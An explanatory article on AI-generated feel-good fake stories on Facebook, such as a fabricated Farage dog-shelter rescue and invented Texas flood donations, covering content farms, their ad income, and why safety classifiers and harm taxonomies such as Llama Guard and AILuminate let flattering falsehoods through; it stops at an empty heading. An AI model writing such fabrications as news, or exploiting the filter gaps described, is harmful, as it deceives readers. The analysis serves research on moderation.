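# Why feel-good fabrications slip past content filters and user skepticism

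## What feel-good fabrications are

Feel-good fabrications are invented stories, images, videos and quotes, presented as true, that show people or events in a kind or uplifting light. Most documented cases come from Facebook, where networks of pages use generative AI to publish them in bulk. These posts regularly get past the filters that platforms and AI developers use against harmful and deceptive material, and past the skepticism of users, many of whom know that pictures can be fake.

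In a typical example, a Facebook page published an AI-generated picture of Nigel Farage, the leader of the British party Reform UK, crouching beside a dog in a blue cape. According to the caption, Farage and his partner, Laure Ferrari, had bought a struggling dog shelter and saved 47 dogs, including this one. The caption also said that trucks had brought beds, food and toys the next morning, and that a sign above every kennel now credited the couple. The story appears to be entirely invented. The post drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions and over 4,000 comments, including one that read, "Many people will vote for a person who shows compassion to animals."

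### The Full Fact investigation

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact traced that post and others like it in a May 2026 investigation, *The Facebook pages using AI to flood feeds with bizarre fake stories*. It covers 11 Facebook pages, with names such as "Britain Awakens" and "Political Brief UK". Full Fact recorded over 100 posts with more than 380,000 reactions in total, and most paired a bogus story with an AI image. Most of the posts were about Farage. Others featured the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, the Restore Britain leader Rupert Lowe and Reform's home affairs spokesman, Zia Yusuf.

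The dog post alone accounts for about a tenth of those reactions, so the typical post got far fewer. Reactions are also a poor measure of how many people believed the posts. Many commenters recognised the fakes, and some of the approval may have come from bots. Martin Innes, who directs Cardiff University's Crime and Security Research Institute, told BBC Wales that page owners often use them to push content into feeds.

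Facebook lists the countries from which people manage a page. Ten of the 11 pages appeared to have at least one manager in Vietnam, sometimes alongside another in the United States or Hong Kong. Facebook gave no location for the other page. All the pages had bought adverts aimed at people in the UK. Together they ran more than 60, which reached an estimated 220,000 accounts, though that figure may count some accounts more than once. Many of the adverts that Full Fact saw showed Farage and invited anyone who still stood by him to "press here", but none told the fake stories directly.

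Meta, Facebook's owner, left several of the pages up until March 2026, when BBC Wales contacted the company about its own similar findings. Another page disappeared later, and Meta removed the last six in May after Full Fact got in touch. Meta cited its rules against harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour (deceiving people about who runs an account or how popular it is). The removals may not have changed much, as Summer reported for BBC Wales in *Overseas 'content farms' creating political deepfakes uncovered* that new pages appeared almost daily during the broadcaster's investigation.

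Full Fact could not establish who was behind the pages. It could not independently verify their listed locations, and nobody running the accounts replied to its messages. The most likely motive is money, since many of the pages linked to outside websites that carried adverts next to longer versions of the stories. Meta did not say whether any of the pages were in its scheme for paying creators. Full Fact found no evidence of a link between the pages and the politicians they praised, and Reform UK said it had no affiliation with the pages.

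The dog story is older than its British version. UK Defence Journal found it on another page, BritNews Uncut, which dates from November 2025 and has two administrators in Vietnam. In that page's version, the shelter had unpaid bills, 72 hours left and 47 dogs facing removal. In an earlier version, from June 2025, the hero was the retired American quarterback Peyton Manning. *Peyton Manning Did NOT Buy 'Maple Creek' Dog Rescue Shelter* (2025), from the fact-checking website Lead Stories, reproduces a post with the same 72 hours, the same 47 dogs, the trucks and the "Forever Home" plaques. Vincent, in *Viral Story About Snoop Dogg Saving 39 Dogs Turns Out to Be AI-Generated*, describes a similar story set in New York, with a rapper as the hero and a smaller kennel.

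Full Fact's 11 pages are also a small sample. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) describes a Belgian and Dutch investigation that found over 750 pages aimed at those two countries, with almost a million posts in two years. Only some of those posts were flattering, and others falsely announced the deaths of celebrities, including the Dutch king.

### Definition and main kinds

A feel-good fabrication is a story that flatters the person in it or comforts the reader. Its central claim is false, but whoever publishes it presents it as true.

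The falsehood is often close to something real. Manning's family did adopt a puppy from a Mississippi rescue group in 2018. In February 2026, a picture of Farage at the bedside of a child with terminal cancer went viral. Full Fact's *Picture of child with cancer edited to include Nigel Farage* (2026) traced it to a genuine photograph of Branson Blevins with his father. Branson, an American boy, had died of leukaemia the previous October. Someone had added Farage to the photograph, and the captions described Branson as a seven-year-old girl whose "final wish" was to meet him.

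Much of the material is invented charity. *Stephen Colbert Did NOT Announce He Was Opening A $10 Million 'Paradise'* (Tereszcuk, 2025) debunked the claim that the American talk-show host had announced a $10 million "paradise" for stray dogs and cats. In other false stories, Barron and Melania Trump built a $10 million church, and Farage gave millions to open homeless centres across Kent. In another, Lowe saved a Manchester café that had once fed him for free when he was an "unknown freelance writer", a detail that seems left over from a version about another celebrity.

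Rescues are the other common subject. Famous people save dogs or abandoned twins, and sometimes an animal saves a person. Kind quotes usually appear inside one of these stories. Manning supposedly said "it's my turn to wait on him" when he adopted the shelter's oldest dog. The hero is often modest, which also gives readers a reason why no newspaper covered the event. Farage enters the hospital room with "no spotlight", and Manning arrives at the kennel with no entourage or announcement.

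Other feel-good fabrications feature unknown people instead of celebrities. Boing Boing's *How AI-generated "sadcore" posts exploit Facebook users for profit* (2025) describes an image of a tearful woman who has no husband or children and baked her own cake for her 42nd birthday. Another common image shows an impossibly detailed wood carving, captioned as a grandfather's work that nobody seems to like. These humble strangers appear to want praise, and thousands of users give it. Longer stories work the same way. In one that Lead Stories (2025) checked, a girl named Lily bids her entire savings of $52.16 at an auction for her late mother's police dog, and the other bidders lower their paddles. Such stories are harder to disprove than the celebrity ones because nobody expects news coverage of an unnamed woman's birthday, whereas Lead Stories could reason that a shelter purchase by Manning would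 have made the news.

### Where the borders lie

Fiction differs from fabrication only in how it is presented, and the presentation can get lost. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Evelyn Tearfully Saying Goodbye To Her Dog Snowbell*, examined a clip set at an animal shelter that does not exist. The original carried a disclaimer that it was made with AI for entertainment and storytelling. Without that disclaimer, a copy of this short sentimental film is a fake.

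Satire can also mislead readers who don't recognise it. Snopes, the American fact-checking site, examined a flattering story in which Snoop Dogg broke with a television network out of solidarity with the country singer Jason Aldean. The story came from a website that describes its content as satire, but some commenters praised Snoop Dogg anyway. Publishers can also use the label as a defence. When BBC Wales asked about a fake video of two politicians kissing, the page's owners called it "obvious" satire and pointed to their captions. The most workable test is probably whether readers can tell that something is satire from the copy they see, without clicking through several pages to find a disclaimer.

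Sad stories told for sympathy are closely related. LA County Animal Care's *When Compassion Is Manipulated* warns of AI images of crying puppies in kennels, posted with claims that the animal will die within hours unless someone acts. These appeal to the same sympathies as the story of the 47 dogs' rescue, but alarm readers instead of reassuring them. Some posts do both, such as one in Full Fact's *More fake pictures of Nigel Farage in hospital circulate online* that shows Farage in an ambulance with a sign asking for prayers, under a caption about a "midnight miracle" in surgery.

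A post's valence, meaning whether it feels positive or negative, can also depend on whose side the reader takes. Several pages invented on-air rows in which a politician stands up to the BBC presenter Laura Kuenssberg, which made the politician look like a plucky underdog and a real journalist look bad. The label "feel-good" describes individual posts rather than publishers, since few publishers stick to one mood. For example, pages that had Farage adopting dogs also showed him in handcuffs.

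### From chain emails to AI slop

Stories of this kind circulated long before AI. Reader's Digest's *Rumor Detectives* retells one in which a couple help a stranded driver change a tyre, and a week later their bank tells them that a grateful Bill Gates has paid off their mortgage. Barbara Mikkelson, who ran Snopes with her husband David, had seen the same story told about Henry Ford, Nat King Cole and Donald Trump, and knew of a version that Oscar Wilde wrote in the 1890s.

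Email made such tales easy to pass on. A 1997 chain letter described a nonexistent seven-year-old with terminal brain cancer and promised a three-cent donation to cancer research for every copy forwarded. In the 1990s, a member of the Snopes message board coined the word "glurge" for the more sentimental stories. Snopes' *What Does 'Glurge' Mean?* defines it as a sentimental story that undermines its own inspirational message by distorting or ignoring the facts. Its example is a story in which Bill Gates tips a waiter $5 after his son tipped $500. The son was 12 when the story first reached Snopes. An earlier version was about John D. Rockefeller, so changing the hero's name is not new.

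On Facebook, people began adding pictures to these stories. At first they had to find the pictures. In December 2019, a page named "I love dogs" posted a photo of a dog that had supposedly saved its owner from a burning house. Lead Stories' *This Dog Did NOT Save Its Owner When His House Was Burning* (2020) showed that the dog had an autoimmune disease. A fact-checker may be able to find the original of a borrowed photograph, but a picture generated to fit the story may have no original.

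NPR's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why* (May 2024) reported that Meta was promising to label some AI-made content soon. Snopes (2025) called AI slop, low-effort AI content published in bulk, "the evolution of spam" and noted how often it had checked celebrities' supposed good deeds. Snopes still used the older word "glurge" for a story about a Colbert dog sanctuary in Malibu, according to Daily Herald's *Colbert not shifting from late-night host to dog rescuer*, and many commenters had thanked Colbert for being so caring.

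### How the filters work

An AI-made post can run into safeguards at two companies, the one whose model generates it and the one whose platform carries it.

Refusal training is the first step, done before the public uses the model. The developer writes a harm taxonomy, a list of categories such as weapons, fraud or sexual images of real people. It gathers example requests in each category and trains the model to decline them. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests, because a model that declines too readily is of little use.

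A safety classifier is a separate model that runs alongside the main one. It reads the request, the output or both, and estimates how likely the text or image is to fall into each harm category. If an estimate passes the developer's threshold, the system blocks the exchange. The classifier does not normally check whether a factual claim is true, such as a claim that a politician bought a kennel.

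Provenance marks record how a file was made. They can be visible logos, invisible watermarks embedded in the pixels, or signed metadata attached to the file. Google uses the first two. Full Fact found the logo of Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, on a picture of Farage with a dog and a woman who looks nothing like Ferrari, so Google's safeguards had let that image through. Other pictures carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. Full Fact ran the part of the hospital picture showing Farage through Google's image search, which identified it as made with Google AI. The result didn't show whether AI had generated the figure from scratch or altered an existing photograph. Snopes uses SynthID in practically all its checks of fake images but advises against relying on it alone. A mark can show that AI made a picture, but an honest illustration would carry the same mark, so it can't show whether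 the caption is true.

In content moderation, a platform's automated systems and human reviewers compare posts with its written rules. The platform can then delete a post, label it or show it to fewer people. Most false statements break no rule, so Meta has also paid outside fact-checkers. *'Found Dog' Posts Are NOT Legit Effort To Find Owner* (Thompson, 2023) explains that the fact-checkers receive lists of posts flagged by Facebook's systems or users, choose which to examine and enter their findings in a Facebook tool, and that Facebook uses the findings to slow the spread of false posts. In the United States, Meta has since replaced this programme with Community Notes, where users write corrections that appear once raters with differing views find them helpful. The fact-checking programme continues in Britain, where Facebook put warnings on some of the Farage stories. Summer reported that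 each time, BBC Wales could find a very similar story without a warning.

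## How pages make the stories and earn from clicks

A warning on one copy of a story does little harm to the people behind it, because they usually have other copies running. They write the story once, swap in different celebrities' names and publish each version on a page for that celebrity's fans. Most versions link to a website full of adverts.

Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) measured one such operation in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, written for the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group. Starting from an investigation in Canada, they traced a network of 340 Facebook pages that also reached the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. People in Vietnam ran most of it. The network had published 355,296 posts since 2025, including 3,919 on a single day in May 2026. The posts drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of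 roughly 270 each, though a few hits probably account for much of the total. The median page had 11,000 followers.

### Setting up the pages

An operator first needs a page that looks like a fan club or a local news outlet. In *Beware Of Fake Fan Pages Spreading False Stories About Your Favorite Celebrities*, Duke (2025) reports that many of these pages are only a few weeks old, while others had a completely different subject until someone renamed them. Renaming a page lets an operator start with its existing followers. Readers can check a page's creation date and earlier names in the same Facebook records that list its managers' countries.

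Duke edits Lead Stories, which calls this material "Viet Spam" because Vietnam appears so often in those records. Its fact-checkers mentioned such networks as early as 2021. By November 2026, Lead Stories had found at least 300 pages aimed at Americans, with stories about more than 500 celebrities, including the rapper 50 Cent and New York mayor Zohran Mamdani.

Pages aimed at readers in the Netherlands have a similar history. *Polarisatie als verdienmodel* ("Polarisation as a business model"), a report by the Dutch foundation Justice for Prosperity, covers 251 of them. One, now called "Nieuws & Verhalen" (News & Stories), was once called "Xtylo jam shahrukh 6691". Operators added 50 Dutch pages in 2024 and 142 in 2025. They first attract followers with neutral posts, and some may buy followers to make a new page look established.

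There are far fewer operators than pages. The foundation's researchers grouped the pages by the website each one sent readers to. Thirty pages with different names and designs led to the same site, and another 14 led to vietwedding.net. The foundation thinks each group probably has a single owner. That seems likely, although separate page owners could also be earning commission from the same website. Lavigne and colleagues found other evidence of coordination in the network they studied, where operators created and renamed pages in synchronised batches.

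Some operators are companies with offices and staff. Belgian and Dutch journalists found over 750 pages aimed at their countries and linked many of them to BeeUp, a firm in Hanoi. Its chief executive, Ngo Dang Hung, agreed to speak to them on camera, which Lead Stories described as a world first. In *Vietnamese nepnieuwsfabrieken verklaren 70 BN’ers onterecht dood op Facebook*, Vermanen, Druijf and colleagues report that he admitted his employees publish fake news and said, "Nobody checks the posts." Swedish fact-checkers had also linked the company to hoaxes in their country. In *Bí ẩn 'Hupchao'*, an article about the Swedish case in the Vietnamese business press, Phương Linh (2026) reported that BeeUp had 1,700 fan pages and 10 million followers.

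Some operators are outside Vietnam. Justice for Prosperity traced 21 pages with over 620,000 combined followers to a young couple in the Dutch city of Groningen, who worked from home and had automated nearly everything. The network replied in writing that it aimed to offer accessible content and had no intention of spreading disinformation or polarising society.

### One story, many names

The pages usually take their subjects from the news. According to Lavigne in CTV News' *‘News slop’ accounts targeting Canadians on Facebook with misinformation* (2026), the accounts use AI to write thousands of fake stories about trending topics. When the American network CBS announced in 2025 that it was cancelling Stephen Colbert's late-night show, dozens of pages turned to stories about him. Silverman (2025), in *Celebrity slop*, identified more than 100 foreign-run pages spreading this sort of material.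 Some claimed that Colbert had adopted abandoned twins. A more successful post, from a page called Rachel Unfiltered, falsely claimed that Colbert and Rachel Maddow, a commentator on the cable channel MSNBC, were planning a show together. It drew over 200,000 reactions, comments and shares.

Once the operator has a subject, they can ask an AI model for the same story about many people. Duke found dozens of nearly identical articles in which different celebrities did or said the same thing. Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, was shot dead on 10 September 2025. Three days later, for example, Lead Stories was already debunking claims that Dolly Parton, Elton John, Kelly Clarkson, a college football coach and a motorcycle racer had honoured Kirk by calling for a moment of silence or going to his funeral. Fan pages for Elton John and college football teams promoted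 these articles.

A story can feature someone with no connection to the event, as long as that person has fans to show it to. Political loyalty doesn't seem to matter either. Lavigne and colleagues found the same templates used for politicians from opposing parties, which suggests that the operators are seeking readers from both sides rather than trying to help one.

Other templates don't depend on a news event, so a page can run them at any time, and other fan pages can reuse them by changing the name. Lead Stories has debunked posts in which various celebrities pay off school lunch debts. A Snopes newsletter featured a story in which Peyton Manning helps a waitress who lost her job for giving him free coffee. The page that published it seemed to exist only for AI images and made-up inspirational stories about him.

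Even the times in these posts are vague enough to reuse. One fake bulletin that Duke examined began "27 Minutes Ago in Los Angeles", and others from the same page used 18 and 35 minutes. Such a post still looks like breaking news to someone who reads it a week later.

Not everything on the pages is invented. Lavigne and colleagues fact-checked 5,894 posts from the network's Canadian news pages and rated 54% of them either false or unsupported by evidence. Typically, these posts took a real topic and added a fabricated quote or statistic, or a fictional account of what happened. Nearly half of the posts received neither rating, so regular readers of such a page would have seen a fair amount of material that seemed to check out. The figure covers only the Canadian news pages, and the rate on celebrity fan pages could be quite different.

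Operators complete the post with an AI image. Some upload it as a silent "video" of one still picture because, as Silverman explains, video is popular on Facebook. The link to the full story goes in the caption or the first comments, and nearly all the posts in the Dutch sample ended with a line such as "read more in the comments". Links don't always lead to the address they show. One that Duke followed appeared to lead to vitalzen.biz but opened a story on feji.io.

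### The Texas floods

Flash floods struck central Texas on 3 and 4 July 2025. By 10 July they had killed nearly 120 people, including more than two dozen children, many of whom had been at camp beside the Guadalupe River. By then, dozens of Facebook posts had announced that sports and music stars were paying for the relief effort. Tuquero (2025) checked some of these posts for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact in *On Facebook, posts about celebrity donations for Texas relief efforts went viral*.

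| Supposed donor | Supposed gift |
|---|---|
| University of Texas Longhorns | $50 million for victims and for search and rescue |
| Jasmine Crockett, Texas congresswoman | $25 million for victims and for search and rescue |
| Mike Evans, Tampa Bay Buccaneers | $15 million |
| George Kittle, San Francisco 49ers | $15 million |
| Lil Wayne, rapper | $10 million |
| Rachel Maddow, MSNBC | $3 million, and handwritten letters to the parents of 27 missing girls |
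| CeeDee Lamb, Dallas Cowboys | $3 million, and a quiet trip to the disaster area to help |
| Patrick Mahomes, Kansas City Chiefs | $1.5 million, and two apartments rented for families |

These gifts add up to $122.5 million. Tuquero found no announcement or news report supporting any of them. There were real donations. News reports of one were easy to find, a joint $1.5 million from the National Football League and its two Texas teams, the Cowboys and the Houston Texans.

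A missing announcement can't completely rule out a private gift, but Crockett's case is clearer because members of Congress have to disclose their finances. Lead Stories (2025) had already used public documents to put her net worth between minus $46,997 and $29,999. To make such a gift, she would have needed more than 800 times the higher figure. By 7 July, she had posted only two items about the recovery effort on her official X account.

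The claims reuse the same details for very different subjects. In these stories, Crockett, a politician, and the Longhorns, a university's sports teams, gave for the same two purposes. Evans and Kittle gave the same amount. Eminem, Mahomes and the retired quarterback Tom Brady each wept or "broke down" at the news before pledging to help. Maddow's gift supposedly came with a moment on camera that "left fans and critics alike stunned", wording that would fit a singer at least as well as a political commentator.

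The operators also reused a rescue story with different celebrities. One AI image showed Maddow helping an elderly woman through waist-deep water, and others showed the singer Rod Stewart carrying people along flooded streets. MEAWW's *Did Tom Brady rescue people and pets during Texas flash flood* covers a version in which Brady saved people and their pets and donated millions, and mentions similar stories about the country singer Jelly Roll and the basketball player Caitlin Clark. According to Sozai's *MADDOW DEBUNKS*, a transcript of a segment on the fakes, Maddow denied taking part in a flood rescue or owning a house in Texas.

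Many of the pages Tuquero cites had names aimed at one group of fans, such as The Buccaneers Hub, Red and Gold Pride, Burnt Orange Blitz and RAP Devotees. Another was called Poesia de Amor ("Love Poetry"), which suggests it once had a different subject. Together, the posts had more than 52,000 shares. Cliff Lampe, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told Tuquero that posts like these get a lot of attention for little effort and are common after disasters.

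Some of the flood stories didn't involve a celebrity. Lead Stories' *FAKE Post and Images Describe Woman Giving Birth During Texas Floods* (2025) examined one from an account called amazingpuppytv. In one of the story's pictures, the mother's wrist disappears into a blanket and part of a hand appears on top. News searches found no credible report of such a birth.

Some comforting falsehoods about the floods didn't come from content farms. One story that week said rescuers had found two girls alive, 30 feet up a tree. Snopes quoted an X user whose heart was "swelling with happiness" at the news. But the story came from false eyewitness accounts, and a local sheriff called it "100% inaccurate", PolitiFact reported. The journalist who had published the story retracted it, and many Facebook pages then deleted or updated their posts. Fan pages that invent their own stories have no source who could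 be mistaken and no editor to issue a retraction.

Invented donation stories are older than generative AI. After Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, fake news sites made up gifts from the boxers Floyd Mayweather and Manny Pacquiao, the sprinter Usain Bolt, and Princes William and Harry. Media Matters' *The fake news that spread about Hurricane Harvey* reports that the Mayweather story alone got more than 544,700 Facebook engagements. So a publisher could already have a hit with an invented donation eight years before the 2025 Texas floods, without an image generator. AI seems to let one operator publish more versions and give each its own picture more quickly.

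### Where the money comes from

Snopes found that the Texas stories reached millions of people on Facebook and that foreign advertising companies probably profited from them.

The money comes from automatic advertising auctions, which most commercial websites use. When a reader opens the page, software offers the empty advertising spaces for sale. Other software bids on behalf of advertisers, often based on the data available about the reader, and the winning advert appears almost at once. The companies that run the auction keep a share of the advertiser's payment, and the website's owner gets the rest. Advertisers can block particular websites, but many are buying a type of reader and never learn exactly where their adverts ran. Blocking is also slow, since the 251 Dutch pages alone led to more than 70 web addresses.

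Lavigne and colleagues found that companies and public-sector bodies, some of them Canadian, had unintentionally funded the network through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges. Full Fact found marks of Google's image tools on some of the Farage pictures, so Google can earn from both the image tools and the advertising.

Nobody outside these operations knows how much they make. Justice for Prosperity says an estimate would require data from the advertising auctions. It argues that the profit margin matters more than the total, because the stories cost almost nothing to produce. Yotam Ophir, who studies misinformation at the University at Buffalo, told Tuquero that the sums are usually very small but can add up for pages with hundreds of thousands of followers.

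Suppose that 100,000 people see a post, one in a hundred follows the link, and the website earns $10 for every thousand visits. The post would bring in $10. These rates are only an illustration, but at similar rates a single post is barely worth a person's time to write, while thousands of automated posts could pay several salaries. An occasional big hit would add to that income. One of the pages in Silverman's investigation posted a still-image video about Vanessa Bryant, the widow of the basketball star Kobe Bryant, with a link in the comments. The video had over 36 million views in four days, which would be worth about $3,600 at the same rates.

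Pages can also earn money from Facebook itself. Gizmodo reported that accounts that consistently posted AI images could be invited to Facebook's Creator Bonus Program, which paid for viral content. Some posts earned a few cents and others hundreds of dollars, so people automated the work and posted up to hundreds of times a day. Beginners could learn from YouTube channels and paid guides, and get ready-made prompts in simple English from Telegram channels.

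In early 2025, around the time Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, it was also revamping its bonuses for creators with high engagement. Silverman, reporting for ProPublica, found 95 pages, with over 7.7 million followers, that regularly posted made-up headlines. Silverman later wrote in Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that Meta removed 81 of them after a review. The ProPublica story warned about what the new bonuses might encourage, but it doesn't establish that Meta had paid those 95 pages.

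Direct payments to feel-good pages are plausible, since Gizmodo's account shows that Meta's older scheme rewarded AI images. But there is still no public list of the pages Meta pays, and the company did not answer Full Fact's question about the Farage pages. The evidence for income from outside adverts is much better, because anyone can follow the links and see the adverts. Operators would also be unlikely to run dozens of websites if Facebook's bonuses were enough. Bonuses would make more sense for pages that post a picture and a caption with no link.

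The websites sometimes contain clues to where their owners are. Lead Stories (2026) traced one story template, about a celebrity's return with a heart-themed project, to a site whose terms of service pointed to Vietnam.

### Illness scares and quarrels

The same networks also publish plenty of stories that aren't uplifting. In June and July 2025, a page called Country Roots Revival announced three times in just over three weeks that Micky Dolenz, the 80-year-old last surviving member of the Monkees, had gone to hospital. It claimed that he had fallen at home, then collapsed on stage, and then had an accident after visiting victims of the Texas floods. Around the time of the third report, Duke happened to be sitting near Dolenz in a California restaurant and got a selfie with him. Dolenz eventually posted a video telling fans that the stories were fake, but in October a related page claimed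 he had been in a motorway crash.

Even these stories include kindness. In the flood story, Dolenz does a good deed as well as getting injured, and in the crash story, his first words to the rescuers are "Is everyone else okay?" Other templates are simply alarming. Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, debunked one used for a long list of celebrities, each of whom supposedly "went live at 3 a.m." to reveal a threat meant to silence them. Vermanen and colleagues counted 70 Dutch celebrities whose deaths the pages had falsely reported.

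None of these investigations reports what share of posts were positive, though Lavigne and colleagues did publish a rate for falsehood. The 54%, the 355,296 posts and the 95 million interactions therefore can't be read as measures of feel-good fabrications.

The closest thing to a comparison is Justice for Prosperity's analysis of one week of activity on the 251 pages it studied, covering 15,526 posts and 353,913 comments. Show business was the most common subject, but those posts averaged fewer than eight comments, while posts about asylum and politics averaged more than forty. Most of the pages (170) carried both kinds. The foundation's explanation is that light news about singers attracts followers and anger then brings in the money.

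The Dutch pages may well work that way, but the evidence is indirect because the foundation counted comments and emoji, not clicks or earnings. Angry people may simply comment more, while someone who enjoys a story about a rescued dog presses "like" and perhaps follows the link. Show business news also differs from stories about good deeds. The pages in the sample targeted Dutch readers and ran many asylum stories, whereas the story about Farage's 47 dogs did extremely well with a British audience.

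Operators probably publish whatever has worked before. Justice for Prosperity collected the full history of one page in the Groningen network, 10,171 posts from October 2023 to February 2026. The page began with humour and lifestyle posts and had no political ones in its first month. Two years later, in the month of a general election, more than half of its posts were political or polarising. Political subjects drew 3.4 times the page's average interaction, and the couple reposted successful items word for word, more than 2,300 times in all.

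## Why AI generators write them on request

The AI tools that content farms rely on refuse some requests, but there are three plausible reasons they would write about an invented good deed. Developers may not have listed pleasant falsehoods as a harm, the request may look like one for fiction, or the harm may begin only when a page publishes the result. All three are partly true, but only the first explains why a filter would treat an invented kindness differently from an invented crime.

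### From a list of harms to a refusal

AI models generally do what users ask unless a rule forbids it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, models should follow instructions except those that "fall into specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". A safe completion gives whatever help the rules allow instead of refusing outright.

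Developers train a safety classifier on example requests and replies that annotators have labeled, so that it sorts new ones the same way. What it flags therefore depends heavily on which harms the developer includes in its taxonomy. According to *Llama Guard* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first safety classifier, the developer also needs guidelines on where to draw the line within each category.

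*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) describes a later version that also handles images. The classifier receives a numbered list of unsafe categories, the conversation with any image the user uploaded, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's reply. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, the categories involved. The correct output for a false story that fits none of the categories is "safe".

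Developers also have to score the result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two measures that Meta uses. The violation rate is how often unsafe content gets through, and the false refusal rate is how often the system turns down a harmless request. A stricter filter that stopped five more requests for bomb recipes but also blocked ten requests for bedtime stories would improve the first score and worsen the second. If the developer hasn't classed invented good deeds as a harm, refusing to write one counts as a false refusal, so the scoring favours models that write them.

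The industry also has a shared safety benchmark, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI systems. Suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts designed to draw out hazardous replies, divided equally among 12 categories. Half are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half confidential so that developers can't train on them. Several AI models judge whether each reply is a violation, and people check a small share of the verdicts. The chatbot then gets a grade between Poor and Excellent. None of the 12 categories covers invented good deeds, so a chatbot could earn an Excellent and still write them on request.

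### Where the dog story fits

The story of Farage and the 47 dogs falls outside three widely used taxonomies.

| Taxonomy | Categories | Closest match for the dog story |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (12) | Violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; weapons of mass harm; self-harm; hate; privacy; intellectual property; defamation; sexual content; specialised advice | Defamation, but the story improves Farage's reputation |
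| Llama Guard 3 (13) | The same 12, with elections as a separate category | Defamation or elections, but the story flatters Farage and contains no voting information |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint (13) | Harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence, each with at least one subcategory | Harassment, but the story attacks nobody |

Defamation comes closest to covering the dog story. Under the AILuminate definition, a defamatory reply is "both verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person". The story is verifiably false, but if anything it helps Farage's reputation.

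This line doesn't quite separate positive stories from negative ones. The false reports that Micky Dolenz had gone to hospital upset his fans, but a fall at home doesn't injure anyone's reputation, so those reports would probably be outside the category too. The invented on-air rows with Laura Kuenssberg could be inside it, even though they flatter the politician.

Ghosh and colleagues hardly consider whether a reply is true, except in cases of defamation. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, they tell annotators to check whether the reply carries a disclaimer and not to assess its accuracy.

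The moderation endpoint is a free service that app developers can use to screen text and images. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Only six of them work on images, and they cover self-harm, sexual content and violence. A picture of a man crouching beside a dog in a cape contains none of these. A caption about a celebrity paying for flood victims' funerals might get some score for violence, because that category includes depictions of death, but the score wouldn't indicate whether the celebrity paid. OpenAI has also published accuracy figures for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it has no figure for falsehood.

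A developer who used any of these lists as the only filter would have no category under which to block the dog story. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT would write it, because the endpoint is a tool for other developers, and OpenAI's own products also rely on the model's training and on monitoring.

The lists reflect choices about which harms to tackle first. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which covers the forerunner of AILuminate, gives several criteria for including a category. One is that countries widely recognise the harm as illegal, and making up a kind act generally isn't illegal. MLCommons acknowledged that its list was incomplete, and it had named defamation as a category but wasn't yet testing for it. Commercial caution may also play a part. One of OpenAI's stated goals in the 2025 *Model Spec* is to protect the company from legal and reputational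 harm, and someone a chatbot has accused of a crime has more reason to sue than someone it has praised.

Filters seem to catch much more once they have a category for the harm. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Llama Guard on the same large set of requests for false news articles. In English, the first version flagged 4.2% of the requests as unsafe, the second 6.1% and the third 42.6%. The researchers attribute the jump mainly to a new defamation label, although the comparison isn't perfectly clean because Meta changed other things between versions.

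Even then, more than half of the requests got through. One asked for an article about how full-time jobs had fallen throughout Joe Biden's presidency. Such an article could mislead readers about the economy, but it describes a trend and doesn't clearly defame anyone. Many gloomy falsehoods can therefore get through as well as flattering ones.

### The same story as fiction and as news

Suppose one user asks for a short story about a retired quarterback who hears that a dog shelter has 72 hours left, buys it and adopts the oldest dog. Another asks for a Facebook news post reporting that Peyton Manning did all this last Tuesday. The two results could share most of their sentences, but only the news post names a real person, gives a date and presents the events as fact.

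A model can detect those differences, so the resemblance to fiction is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Telling a false news post from a true one is much harder, because a press officer announcing a real donation would ask for the same format, with a real name and a recent date. Some of the donations after the Texas floods were real, and somebody had to write the announcements. A model's training data also doesn't cover last week's events, so the model would have to search for them.

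When in doubt, developers and testers mostly lean towards helping. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to assume benign intent and usually to count an ambiguous reply as harmless. Ghosh and colleagues also allow characters in a story to say things that a chatbot shouldn't say in its own voice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI considers insisting on an ethical justification first a violation.

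OpenAI also treats truthfulness as a default, which a user can override only with an explicit instruction, so that any departure from the facts is transparent. This seems sensible for a novelist, who needs a model to invent events. It works less well for the news post, because the eventual readers, unlike the person who gives the instruction, don't know that the story is false.

These rules are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The request about Manning rests on such a premise, so the change could affect it, although the model may have no way to know the premise is false. Two months later, the company reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old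 and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Some evidence suggests that mistaking requests for fiction isn't the main reason models write fabrications. Khan and colleagues asked models for articles about real countries and public figures, without mentioning a story or a novel, and the models wrote most of the articles. But the prompts presented each false claim as true, so a model could have taken them for honest requests from a journalist.

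*Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025) covers 14 small models that researchers openly asked for fake headlines. In some prompts, they requested a "believable fake news headline" that could pass for the work of a real news source. Google's Gemma 3 produced a large number, though many were repetitive. That request can't be mistaken for journalism, but a headline writer for a satirical website might still make it.

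### What one conversation leaves out

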